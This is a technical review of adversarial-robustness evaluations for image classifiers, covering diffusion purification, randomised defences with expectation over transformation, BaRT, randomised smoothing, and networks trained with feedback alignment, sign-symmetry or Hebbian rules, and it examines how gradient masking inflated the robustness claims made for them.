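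The DiffPure paper also cited the defence's higher accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack than under AutoAttack as evidence against gradient masking. This evidence is weak because the black-box attack's failure to do better does not show that the gradients were accurate, although its success would have revealed a problem. DiffPure's random noise also makes it hard for Square Attack to identify which changes improve its score.

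Later evaluations found much less robustness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) showed that the adjoint gradient depends on the quality of the numerical solver. It proposed approximating the gradient with a surrogate process instead, and found PGD more effective than AutoAttack against these defences. *ADBM* (2024) and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed the full gradient by checkpointing, which saves only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This takes longer but gives the exact derivative.

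Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used checkpointing with Auto-PGD and EOT. They also saved the random noise from the forward pass so the recomputed steps matched the originals. The table compares their results with earlier ones for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Two of the earlier figures come from a comparison in *TARO* by Wesego and Rooshenas (2026).

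| Attack on DiffPure | Listed or measured by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Wesego and Rooshenas | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack with the adjoint gradient | Original evaluation | 70.64% |
| PGD with EOT | Wesego and Rooshenas | 51.25% |
| Auto-PGD with EOT and the full gradient | Du and colleagues | 45.69% |
| The same, with predictions averaged over 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 42.75% |

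The rows differ in test images and settings as well as gradients, so the fall of nearly 40 points cannot be attributed entirely to the gradient. The order is still informative, because BPDA was the weakest attack on DiffPure even though it had broken PixelDefend, which also replaces the input with a more natural image. Attacks using the exact derivative found weaknesses in DiffPure that BPDA's approximation missed. For iterated JPEG, by contrast, a longer and more exact backward pass made the attack worse.

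*DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss that pushes the intermediate images away from their normal course. Unlike the CW loss, it is computed from these images instead of the logits, so its gradient from an early denoising step skips the derivatives of all later steps and the classifier. In principle, it can therefore overcome a fault in $J_g$ that no logit loss could. *DiffAttack* reports large gains over earlier attacks, but it also introduced a memory-saving way to backpropagate, so the gains cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

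Du and colleagues found DiffAttack weaker than their own attack with full gradients. When they averaged predictions over 50 purifications, DiffAttack left 61.57% accuracy on DiffPure's type of diffusion model, while their attack left 42.75%. They blame DiffAttack's added loss, which directs the attack towards distorted reconstructions as well as wrong answers. The two attacks also differ in their code, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either.

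The computation needed for a proper evaluation remains a problem. Räber and colleagues spent about 2,000 GPU hours on a learned stand-in for a diffusion defence, but it gave no useful gradient. Accuracy was 69% under an attack with perturbations limited to 8/255, compared with 68% without an attack. Their exact-gradient attack on a version with nine denoising steps reduced accuracy to about 20%, but attacking 64 images took two days on two high-end A100 GPUs. Guesmi and Shafique could not fit the full calculation for DiffPure on their hardware.

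By 2026, researchers widely accepted that the early evaluations had overstated robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, states that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of such defences because of obfuscated gradients, and describes full gradients as the usual remedy. It still evaluates its own method with a full-gradient version of AutoAttack, so that the results can be compared with those for adversarial training, but cites evidence that PGD with EOT is a stronger attack.

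Newer purifiers have much higher reported robustness. Wesego and Rooshenas's method, TARO, adjusts the image by gradient descent towards a target that combines denoised versions at two or three noise levels, instead of running the denoising process once from start to finish. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two-level version kept 88.27% accuracy under PGD with EOT, well above the 75.28% that RobustBench's best model kept under AutoAttack.

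That attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient through TARO's optimisation loop. When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the full loop with AutoAttack and EOT, on 128 images, accuracy fell to 71.09%. A variant that also uses a trained model of adversarial changes was much more accurate, scoring 86.91% under the first attack and 87.50% under the second. Wesego and Rooshenas were testing their own defence, as DiffPure's creators had. DiffPure's accuracy of 70.64% fell by more than 25 points when other researchers attacked it with exact gradients.

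## Evidence from randomised defences

A gradient computed against a randomised defence can be exact for one random draw and still mislead an attacker, because the defence makes its next prediction with a different draw.

Suppose a defender protects the four-pixel model by tossing a coin. On heads, the image stays as it is. On tails, every pixel moves one place to the right, and the last pixel goes to the front. The model classifies the original image, $(0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6)$, correctly either way, with a margin of 0.5 on heads and 0.8 on tails. The gradient of the margin is $(3, -2, 1, -1)$ on heads and $(-2, 1, -1, 3)$ on tails. One signed step against the heads version, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, gives the earlier adversarial image, $(0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7)$, and a margin of $-0.2$. On tails, this image has a margin of 1.5, up from 0.8, so the attack has made the classifier more confident in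 the right answer.

### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average over all draws. Write $t$ for a random transformation and $p(t)$ for its probability. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] = \sum_t p(t)\, L(f(t(x)), y).$$

The probabilities do not depend on the image, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

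$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] = \sum_t p(t)\, \nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\right].$$

The attacker can therefore draw a few transformations, compute the ordinary gradient through each one, and average the results.

For the coin toss, the average gradient of the margin is $(0.5, -0.5, 0, 1)$. The slope for the fourth pixel is $-1$ on heads and 3 on tails, so a single draw gives the wrong sign half the time. More draws give a better estimate of the average slope.

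| Draws averaged | Standard error of the slope | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.15 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.5% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.3% |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The error also depends on how much the gradients vary between draws, not on how many transformations are possible.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as fooling a classifier whose answer can change from run to run. *Stochastic Security* (2020) treats the classifier's output as the average of its logits over all draws. An attack then succeeds only if it changes the class with the largest average logit, and the attacker needs enough draws to estimate that average accurately. Evaluations typically used 10 to 30 draws. Athalye and colleagues also reported a strict test, in which an attack on an image succeeds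 only if the classifier gets the image wrong in ten out of ten runs.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The first resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330. The second pads it with zeros to 331 by 331 pixels, with the image at a random position in the frame. Together, the steps can produce 12,528 results for each image. The defence needs no retraining and reduces accuracy only slightly. Inception-v3, one of the networks, still correctly classified 97.3% of the images it had previously got right.

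The attacker attacked the defence in three ways, using the bare network, one fixed pattern of resizing and padding, or 21 fixed patterns at once. The table shows the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3.

| Patterns used by the attacker | FGSM, $\varepsilon = 10/255$ | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 96.9% |
| One | 51.8% | 97.4% |
| 21 | 32.8% | 62.9% |

The strongest result, 32.8%, came from a single step of FGSM. This does not mean that the Carlini-Wagner loss was worse than cross-entropy, because the attacks also differ in how much they change the image. FGSM always uses the whole perturbation limit. The full Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its examples probably lay only just across the decision boundary for the patterns it used, and a new pattern could easily push them back. In a separate test, resizing the image by a single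 pixel raised accuracy under this attack from 2.6% to 97.8%.

Xie and colleagues agreed that an attack on all 12,528 patterns would be stronger, but called it "computationally impossible" and added that it might not converge. Athalye and colleagues did not need to cover every pattern because they sampled new ones at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, even under the ten-out-of-ten test, and reached a randomly chosen target class every time. They concluded that the original attack had overfitted to its 21 fixed patterns.

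The defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, had come second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition. The combination scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone. This is good evidence that it resists those attacks, but little evidence of how it would perform against an attack designed for random resizing.

### Stochastic activation pruning

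Dhillon and colleagues (2018) proposed a defence called stochastic activation pruning. It sets some of each network layer's outputs to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of each output, and scales up the rest to compensate. They evaluated it with an attack that takes one gradient step.

Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradients from ten random draws at each. They also had to repair the backward pass, which divided by numbers very close to zero and produced exploding gradients. Averaging alone would not have fixed this, because one enormous gradient can outweigh the other nine. With both changes, accuracy fell to 9% at $\varepsilon = 0.015$ and to 0% at 0.031. Under the ten-out-of-ten test, it was still below 10% at 0.031.

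The EOT formula is only approximate for this defence because the averaged gradient ignores how the pruning probabilities change with the image. The approximation was evidently good enough for the attack to work.

### When one draw per step is enough

Athalye and colleagues had described a gradient from a single random draw as ineffective against randomised defences. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this by rerunning published attacks without EOT.

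| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success | Steps × draws without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 × 1 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 × 1 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 × 1 | 100% |

An attack with many small steps barely changes the image between steps, so the random draws at successive steps average out much as several draws at one step would. The main weakness of the original pruning evaluation was therefore probably that it used a single step, rather than a single draw.

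EOT becomes useful when the defence is more random. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and ran targeted attacks with 1,000 gradient computations each. The attacks succeeded on 40.3% of images when they averaged gradients over ten noise draws at each of 100 steps, and on 34.8% when they used one draw at each of 1,000 steps.

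### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Researchers later tried to make the randomness harder to average out. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined many individually weak defences into one, called BaRT. For each prediction, BaRT picks several image transformations from a pool of 25, gives them random settings and applies them in random order. The pool includes blurring, swirling, adding noise, changing colours and JPEG compression.

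According to a post on NVIDIA's developer site, a network defended with BaRT still had the right class among its five best guesses (top-5 accuracy) for 57.1% of ImageNet images under attack. The post describes this as a 24-fold improvement over earlier defences, which implies a baseline of about 2.4%. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) gives adversarial training as that baseline.

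Raff and colleagues' attack combined EOT with BPDA. For BPDA, they trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because the original code was not public, and compared this attack with others on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every attack used the cross-entropy loss and ran for 40 steps, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Gradient used for the transformations | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
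|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained stand-ins | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact wherever one exists | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Using the trained stand-ins worked less well than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of a stand-in could depend only on input pixels up to ten places away. Cropping and enlarging a picture 224 pixels wide can move its contents much further than that, so the stand-in could not learn this transformation. The stand-ins were also trained only on untransformed images, but in the attack most received images that other transformations had already changed. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of about ten transformations, so one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

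Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type they could. They used 33 transformations, all differentiable or replaced with smooth versions, and tuned the settings automatically to maximise robustness. They also designed a new attack against it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
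| Cross-entropy with EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On the same datasets and at the same limits, a network adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method kept 45.30% and 37.10%. The tuned defence was less robust than adversarial training on both datasets, and much less robust on the larger images.

AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops as soon as the classifier makes one mistake. A randomised classifier may make that mistake by chance and label the same image correctly on the next run. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted a single mistake as a success, the classifier kept 77.34% accuracy on Imagenette under AutoAttack.

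### How the loss weights the draws

The choice of loss matters in a new way when an attack averages over draws, because it decides how much each draw counts. Take two classes, and let $m_i$ be the margin on draw $i$. The gradient of the average cross-entropy over $n$ draws is

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + e^{m_i}}\, \nabla_x m_i.$$

Each draw's weight is the wrong class's probability, which is close to 1 if the attack has already turned that draw into an error and close to 0 if the classifier gets it confidently right. If the attack instead lowers the average margin, every draw has a weight of 1.

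Some attacks use a different version of cross-entropy that averages the softmax probabilities over the draws before taking the logarithm. Each draw's weight is then $p_i(1-p_i)$, up to a factor shared by all draws, where $p_i$ is the probability of the true class. This favours draws near the decision boundary.

| Margin on the draw | Average of cross-entropies | Cross-entropy of average probability | Average margin |
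|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (already an error) | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1 |

Suppose an attacker samples four draws from a randomised defence. The model is wrong on the first, with a margin of −5, and right on the other three, each with a margin of 5. Brightening a certain pixel would raise the margin on the first draw and lower it equally fast on the other three. An attack on the average margin brightens the pixel, which moves the three correct draws closer to an error. An attack on the average cross-entropy darkens the pixel, because the first draw has about 50 times the combined weight of the other three. Darkening lowers the margin on the draw that is already wrong and raises it on the three that are right.

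Uneven weights also make the gradient noisier. Before any draw has failed, a draw with a margin of 5 gets about 150 times the weight of one with a margin of 10. Averaging ten draws may then be little better than using a single draw.

Equal weights are not ideal either, because the attack keeps working on draws that already produce errors. Applying the floor in the original Carlini-Wagner objective to each draw separately would give those draws no weight, so the attack would work only on the others.

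Another option is to average the logits across draws and apply cross-entropy to the average. The same factor then scales every draw's gradient, and it depends only on the average margin. With two classes, signed steps would match those taken on the margin of the average logits, as long as the softmax does not saturate.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared these objectives on their tuned Imagenette defence, with ten draws per step. The table shows the accuracy left.

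| Objective | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of cross-entropies | 82.34% | 73.36% | 71.70% |
| Cross-entropy of average probability | 82.37% | 71.05% | 65.06% |
| Margin of average logits | 80.67% | 66.11% | 58.26% |

The order fits the weights, as does their finding that cross-entropy on the average logits was among the strongest options, along with the margin. That finding suggests that the gain came more from averaging the logits than from replacing cross-entropy. The margin attack also had the least variable gradients of the three. With 200 steps, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered accuracy from 70.67% to 62.48% under the margin attack, but not under the average of cross-entropies, where accuracy was 74.81% with 5 draws and 76.06% with 20.

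However, the first row, the baseline attack, differs from the others in more than its loss. In every other attack, Sitawarin and colleagues applied the transformations in the same order for all the draws within a step, which makes the gradient slightly biased but less noisy. When they fixed the order in the baseline too, accuracy under this attack fell from 70.79% to 51.44%, so the order could explain the whole advantage of the other objectives over it. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison, and the gap between them at 800 steps is about 7 points.

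The rest of the new attack's strength came from two changes behind the logits. One technique alters $J_f$ by giving less weight to gradients that pass through a network's convolutional blocks than to those that take the shortcuts around them. The other, an optimiser called AggMo, averages out noise over time by adding up gradients from earlier steps at several rates of decay. Accuracy under attack was 23% with AggMo but without the new loss, 51% with the new loss and the shortcut technique but no momentum, and 6% with all three. A better loss makes fuller use of each random draw, but the attack still has to average out the variation in $J_g$ and $J_f$.

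### Does randomness raise the attacker's cost?

For white-box attacks, Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence on which an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find is no more robust than one on which it takes one second. Defenders can still argue that an attack needing so much averaging takes too much computation to matter. In its post, NVIDIA credits BaRT with making the computation prohibitive for attackers.

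The attacks in these experiments also took a modest amount of computation. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed more than 1,000 steps, with ten random draws per step, before accuracy levelled off. That is over 10,000 gradients per image, whereas the original Carlini-Wagner attack could use 200,000. The computation may be a bigger problem for the defender, since adversarial training has to attack every training image many times. Sitawarin and colleagues had to limit each attack to 50 steps when they trained their defence this way. Its accuracy under attack rose from 6.34% to 8.68% on Imagenette and from 29.91% to 41.30% on CIFAR-10, still below the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

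The reply is stronger for black-box attacks. When a defence uses random preprocessing, an attacker who can only query the model struggles to tell whether the loss changed because of a small change to the input or because of the noise. Gao and colleagues accept that this hinders an attacker with few queries. But the attacker may be able to work out which transformations the defence uses and average over them on another machine, unless the defender keeps changing them. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still lists random preprocessing as one of two ways to mislead such attackers, but says it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The other way, distorting the scores after the prediction, leaves the predicted class unchanged.

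*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) reports a similar result for networks that label every pixel of a scene. Transforming the input made these networks much more robust to attacks that ignored the transformation, but only marginally more robust to attacks that took it into account.

### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues also argue that random preprocessing has a more basic limit. To stay accurate, a network must give the same answer whichever transformation the defence draws, a property called invariance. But transformations that don't change a network's answers can't protect it. The coin toss gave some protection because shifting the image changes the four-pixel model's response so much. A change must be at least about 0.38 per pixel to make the model wrong on both heads and tails, whereas 0.1 is enough without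 the defence.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a classifier that has one input $x$, drawn from a bell curve centred on 1 for one class and on −1 for the other. The attacker can move $x$ by up to 1. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that survive the attack. The last column, calculated from their formulas, gives the surviving inputs as a share of all inputs.

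| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct inputs that survive | All inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, threshold adjusted | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

At this perturbation limit, the share of all inputs that survive the attack never changes. Robustness rises on their measure, then falls as the classifier regains its accuracy, because the measure excludes inputs that the classifier gets wrong before the attack. The noise causes errors only on inputs that the attack would have broken anyway.

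Experiments on real networks show the same pattern. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with Gaussian noise added to their inputs, before and after the networks were trained on noisy images. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time before this training, but the network's accuracy was 14.7%, barely above guessing. Training raised accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%. On Imagenette, with up to six BaRT transformations, similar training raised accuracy above 90% and the attack success rate to nearly 100%.

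Gao and colleagues expected the same trade-off in DiffPure, because it adds noise and then removes it. In 2022, before the stronger attacks on DiffPure appeared, they warned that its evaluation might have used too few steps and draws.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomness can also support a proof of robustness. Randomised smoothing, as Cohen and colleagues (2019) developed it, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. If the vote is too close, it gives no answer.

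Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the winning class to a noisy copy, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Write $p = \Phi(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies moves by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations and still overlaps heavily with the old one. The winning class's probability therefore cannot fall below $\Phi(a - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as

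$$d < \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, no change shorter than 0.58 can alter the majority answer. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee holds with a high probability that the defender chooses in advance.

If an attack may change every pixel, the guarantee covers only very small changes. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 12. A radius of 0.58 allows every value to change by less than half a level out of 255. The successful attacks that Gao and colleagues ran at 8/255 therefore do not contradict the proof. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. A ResNet-50 classified 75.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly without noise, while the noise-trained versions that replaced it in their tests scored 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 57% at $\sigma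 = 0.5$.

The proof of this bound uses only the share of votes, so the bound would hold even if the network's gradient were zero everywhere. It does not depend on how thoroughly anyone searched for adversarial examples, whereas the accuracy measured after a failed attack does.

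## Evidence from networks whose training follows no loss gradient

Some learning rules change a network's weights without following the gradient of a loss, and several research groups have reported that networks trained this way resist gradient-based attacks. The argument for expecting this has three steps:

1. Training did not set the weights by following the gradient of a loss.
2. The gradient of a loss therefore carries little information about the network.
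3. An attack that follows such a gradient will therefore fail.

Step 2 does not follow if the network is differentiable. The four-pixel model had a useful input gradient even though it was never trained. If backpropagation and some other rule produced the same weights in the same architecture, the two networks would have the same adversarial examples.

In *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) provide a direct test by training two-class linear classifiers on the 0-1 loss, which counts errors. A small change to the weights usually leaves this count the same, so the parameter gradient is zero almost everywhere, and they found the weights by trial and error instead. But the trained classifier still computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient of that sum with respect to the pixels is the weight vector. One step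 along the signs of these weights was enough to break the classifiers.

| Data | Perturbation limit (0-to-1 scale) | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0625 | 81.1% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.0625 | 67.5% | 1% |

A learning rule can still affect an attack indirectly. The software may return the rule's own training signal when an attacker requests a gradient. The rule may let the logits grow until the softmax saturates, or allow units that have no useful derivative. It may also find weights that are actually more robust. Each would raise the measured accuracy under attack, but they require different attacks.

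### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation computes the parameter gradient by passing an error signal from the output layer back towards the input. The signal at layer $l$ is

$$\delta_l = \phi'(a_l) \odot W_{l+1}^\top \delta_{l+1},$$

where $a_l$ is the layer's weighted input, $\phi'$ is the slope of its activation function, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The transposed matrix $W_{l+1}^\top$ contains the same weights as the forward pass, used in the opposite direction. Neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this, because its forward and backward connections are physically separate and no known mechanism keeps them equal. They call this the weight transport problem.

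Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) avoided the problem with feedback alignment, which replaces each transposed matrix with a random one:

$$\delta_l = \phi'(a_l) \odot B_{l+1} \delta_{l+1}.$$

The matrices $B$ never change, but the network can still learn because its forward weights gradually adapt to them until the random feedback carries a useful signal. The error at the output still comes from a loss, usually cross-entropy, but the updates to the weights below the last layer do not follow that loss's gradient. Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, cites measurements on two large image networks in which the updates stayed more than 80 degrees away from the true gradient in most layers, close to the angle of about 90 degrees between unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions.

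Akrout suspected that the inaccurate gradients from feedback alignment would make poor attacks. He trained small convolutional networks with backpropagation and with feedback alignment, then attacked each with FGSM and two ten-step methods. The attacks on the feedback-alignment network sent the error back through the random matrices used in its training. On MNIST, that network's accuracy stayed at about 97% for every perturbation limit from 0 to 1, while the backpropagation network's accuracy fell almost to zero.

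These attacks were unlikely to work. An attack has to propagate the error one step further than training does, from the first hidden layer to the pixels. The true gradient uses $W_1^\top$ for this step, while feedback alignment uses $B_1$. Training never uses $B_1$, because pixels have no weights to update, so nothing aligns $W_1$ with it. Even if all the later layers had aligned perfectly, multiplying by $B_1$ would turn the error into a practically random pattern of pixel changes.

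The 97% cannot be true robust accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the true figure is at most about 11% once the limit reaches 0.5, as it was for the error-correcting codes. The flat line is odd even for an attack in a random direction, because changes that large should make the digits unreadable. Perhaps many gradients were exactly zero, so the images never changed, but Akrout does not report the size of the gradients.

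In Akrout's transfer test, adversarial examples made on the backpropagation network also fooled the feedback-alignment network, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The feedback-alignment network therefore had weaknesses that the white-box attacks had missed, although Akrout's abstract describes feedback alignment as "providing actual robustness". On CIFAR-10 the white-box attacks did lower the feedback-alignment network's accuracy, but more slowly than the backpropagation network's.

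### A better loss through the wrong matrices

For a network with one hidden layer, the true input gradient and the one that feedback alignment computes are

$$W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top \nabla_z L \qquad \text{and} \qquad B_1 D_1 B_2 \nabla_z L,$$

where $D_1$ holds the slopes of the hidden units. Switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss changes $\nabla_z L$ and leaves $B_1$ and $B_2$ in place.

The four-pixel model shows the effect. Its true weights are $(2, -1, 1, 0)$ for class A and $(-1, 1, 0, 1)$ for class B. The table shows one signed step to lower the margin, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for three versions of the backward pass. One uses the true weights, another uses the random weights $(1, 2, -1, -1)$ for class A and $(-1, 1, 1, 1)$ for class B, and the third uses only the signs of the true weights.

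| Weights in the backward pass | Computed gradient of the margin | New image | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | $(3, -2, 1, -1)$ | (0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7) | −0.2 |
| Random | $(2, 1, -2, -2)$ | (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7) | 0.4 |
| Signs only | $(2, -2, 1, -1)$ | (0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7) | −0.2 |

With the random weights, two of the four pixels move the wrong way, and the margin falls by 0.1 instead of 0.7. Cross-entropy gives the same three images, because with two classes the losses differ only by a positive factor.

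Averaging gradients with EOT does not help either, because it removes only errors that change from draw to draw. The matrices are fixed, so every gradient contains the same error, although papers on these rules often call the gradients noisy.

A white-box attacker can fix this by using the true gradient. The attacker already has the trained weights, so they can load them into an ordinary copy of the network and differentiate it with standard software. Unlike BPDA, this requires no approximation.

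### The BioTorch benchmark

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021), in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*, introduced BioTorch, a library for training networks with such rules. They compared backpropagation with five alternatives on CIFAR-10, using a 20-layer ResNet. Two of these were feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment, the latter of which sends the output error straight to each layer through its own random matrix. The other three were sign-symmetry rules, whose backward weights have the same signs as the forward weights but different sizes. The sizes are all equal in uSF, random and fixed in frSF, and random but changed after every training update in brSF.

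Without an attack, the sign-symmetry networks were about 89% accurate, compared with 90% for backpropagation. With the same optimiser, feedback alignment reached 70% and direct feedback alignment 68%.

Under FGSM and three versions of PGD, with perturbation limits up to 0.1, the two random-feedback networks lost little accuracy. The sign-symmetry networks lost much more, though frSF and brSF lost less than uSF, and the backpropagation network's accuracy also fell sharply. This order matches how much information about the forward weights each backward pass contains. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, none of the alternative rules improved on backpropagation. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout interpret the order as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since the least accurate networks were the most robust, but the advantage should then also have appeared under gradient-free attacks.

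Another gradient-free attack, which changes up to five pixels by any amount, worked less well on models trained with feedback alignment and the sign-symmetry rules than on models trained with backpropagation. This difference may be real, but it concerns a different threat model from small changes to every pixel, and both gradient-free tests used only 500 images.

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout expected white-box attacks to weaken because the learning rules add noise to the gradients. That can happen only if the attacks use the learning rule's backward pass, so their attacks probably did. This mistake is easy to make because, if a layer's code defines the backward pass with a feedback matrix, the attack software gets the feedback version of the gradient without warning. Running PGD on the same weights with both the exact backward pass and the feedback version would show how much of the networks'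 advantage under white-box attack comes from this mistake.

Other work combines direct feedback alignment with an optical processor that physically hides some of the parameters. An attacker who cannot read those parameters does not have white-box access, so such results depend on keeping the parameters secret.

### Fine-tuning with sign-symmetry

In *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025) used sign-symmetry only for fine-tuning. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet with backpropagation, then fine-tuned all the weights for each task with either backpropagation or sign-symmetry. The two methods gave similar accuracy without an attack, but under FGSM and five-step PGD the sign-symmetry networks were much more accurate, by up to 71.88 percentage points.

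Berriche and colleagues attribute the robustness to approximate gradients, which they say obfuscate the exact gradients that attacks depend on. This explanation is close to a description of gradient masking. They expected the advantage to disappear under black-box attacks, and it largely did. They used the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily changed image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified, and HopSkipJump, which estimates gradients from the predicted labels alone. The accuracies below are averages of their results for three networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

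| Fine-tuning rule | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| uSF | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| frSF | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| brSF | 15.1% | 9.9% |

The 15.1% for brSF depends heavily on one network, which kept 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet.

The sample was probably very small. The paper reports 5,000 test images per dataset, but every accuracy in its classification tables is a multiple of 1/32, apart from rounding, and training used batches of 32. If each figure covers a single batch, each image changes accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. The largest white-box gap would then be 23 images out of 32, which is too many to be due to chance, but the differences between single black-box results would mean very little. On a third dataset, MS COCO, some networks were more accurate under attack than without one. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 fine-tuned with backpropagation rose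 from 53.1% to 68.7% under the Boundary Attack, which is impossible if both figures cover the same images and the attack did not alter images that were already misclassified.

Berriche and colleagues also attacked image-retrieval networks, which find pictures similar to a query. With a perturbation limit of 0.5, the sign-symmetry versions of one network kept a retrieval score of about 40% on ImageNet, and the backpropagation version kept about 12%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker at that limit could turn every query the same grey, so the network would return the same pictures each time and score at most a few per cent over 100 classes. Both figures therefore overstate robustness, and the five-step attacks were too weak even for the backpropagation version.

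They conclude that a fair comparison needs attacks designed for biologically inspired learning rules. These networks don't seem to need such specialised attacks. The obvious next test would be ordinary PGD with the true gradient, run for more steps. They did not try a CW loss, which would be worth adding only once the backward pass is right.

### Hebbian learning

Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. It sends no error signal backwards, so there is no feedback matrix for an attack to use by mistake.

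Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, trained a hidden layer of 2,000 units with a rule of this kind. Each unit compares the image with its own weights and produces a similarity $u_k$. A softmax over the similarities then makes the units compete, giving each a share $y_k$ of the total activity. The weight from pixel $i$ to unit $k$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta \, y_k \, (x_i - u_k w_{ik}),$$

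where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Units that win a large share move towards the current image, and the second term keeps each unit's weight vector close to length 1. Over time, each unit's weights come to resemble the average of a group of similar images.

This rule trains the hidden weights without labels or a loss gradient, but Moraitis and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, it minimises a cross-entropy between the causes the model infers for the images and the true causes. A final layer then learns to name the digits by ordinary training on cross-entropy. It is therefore misleading to describe this network as "trained without loss minimisation".

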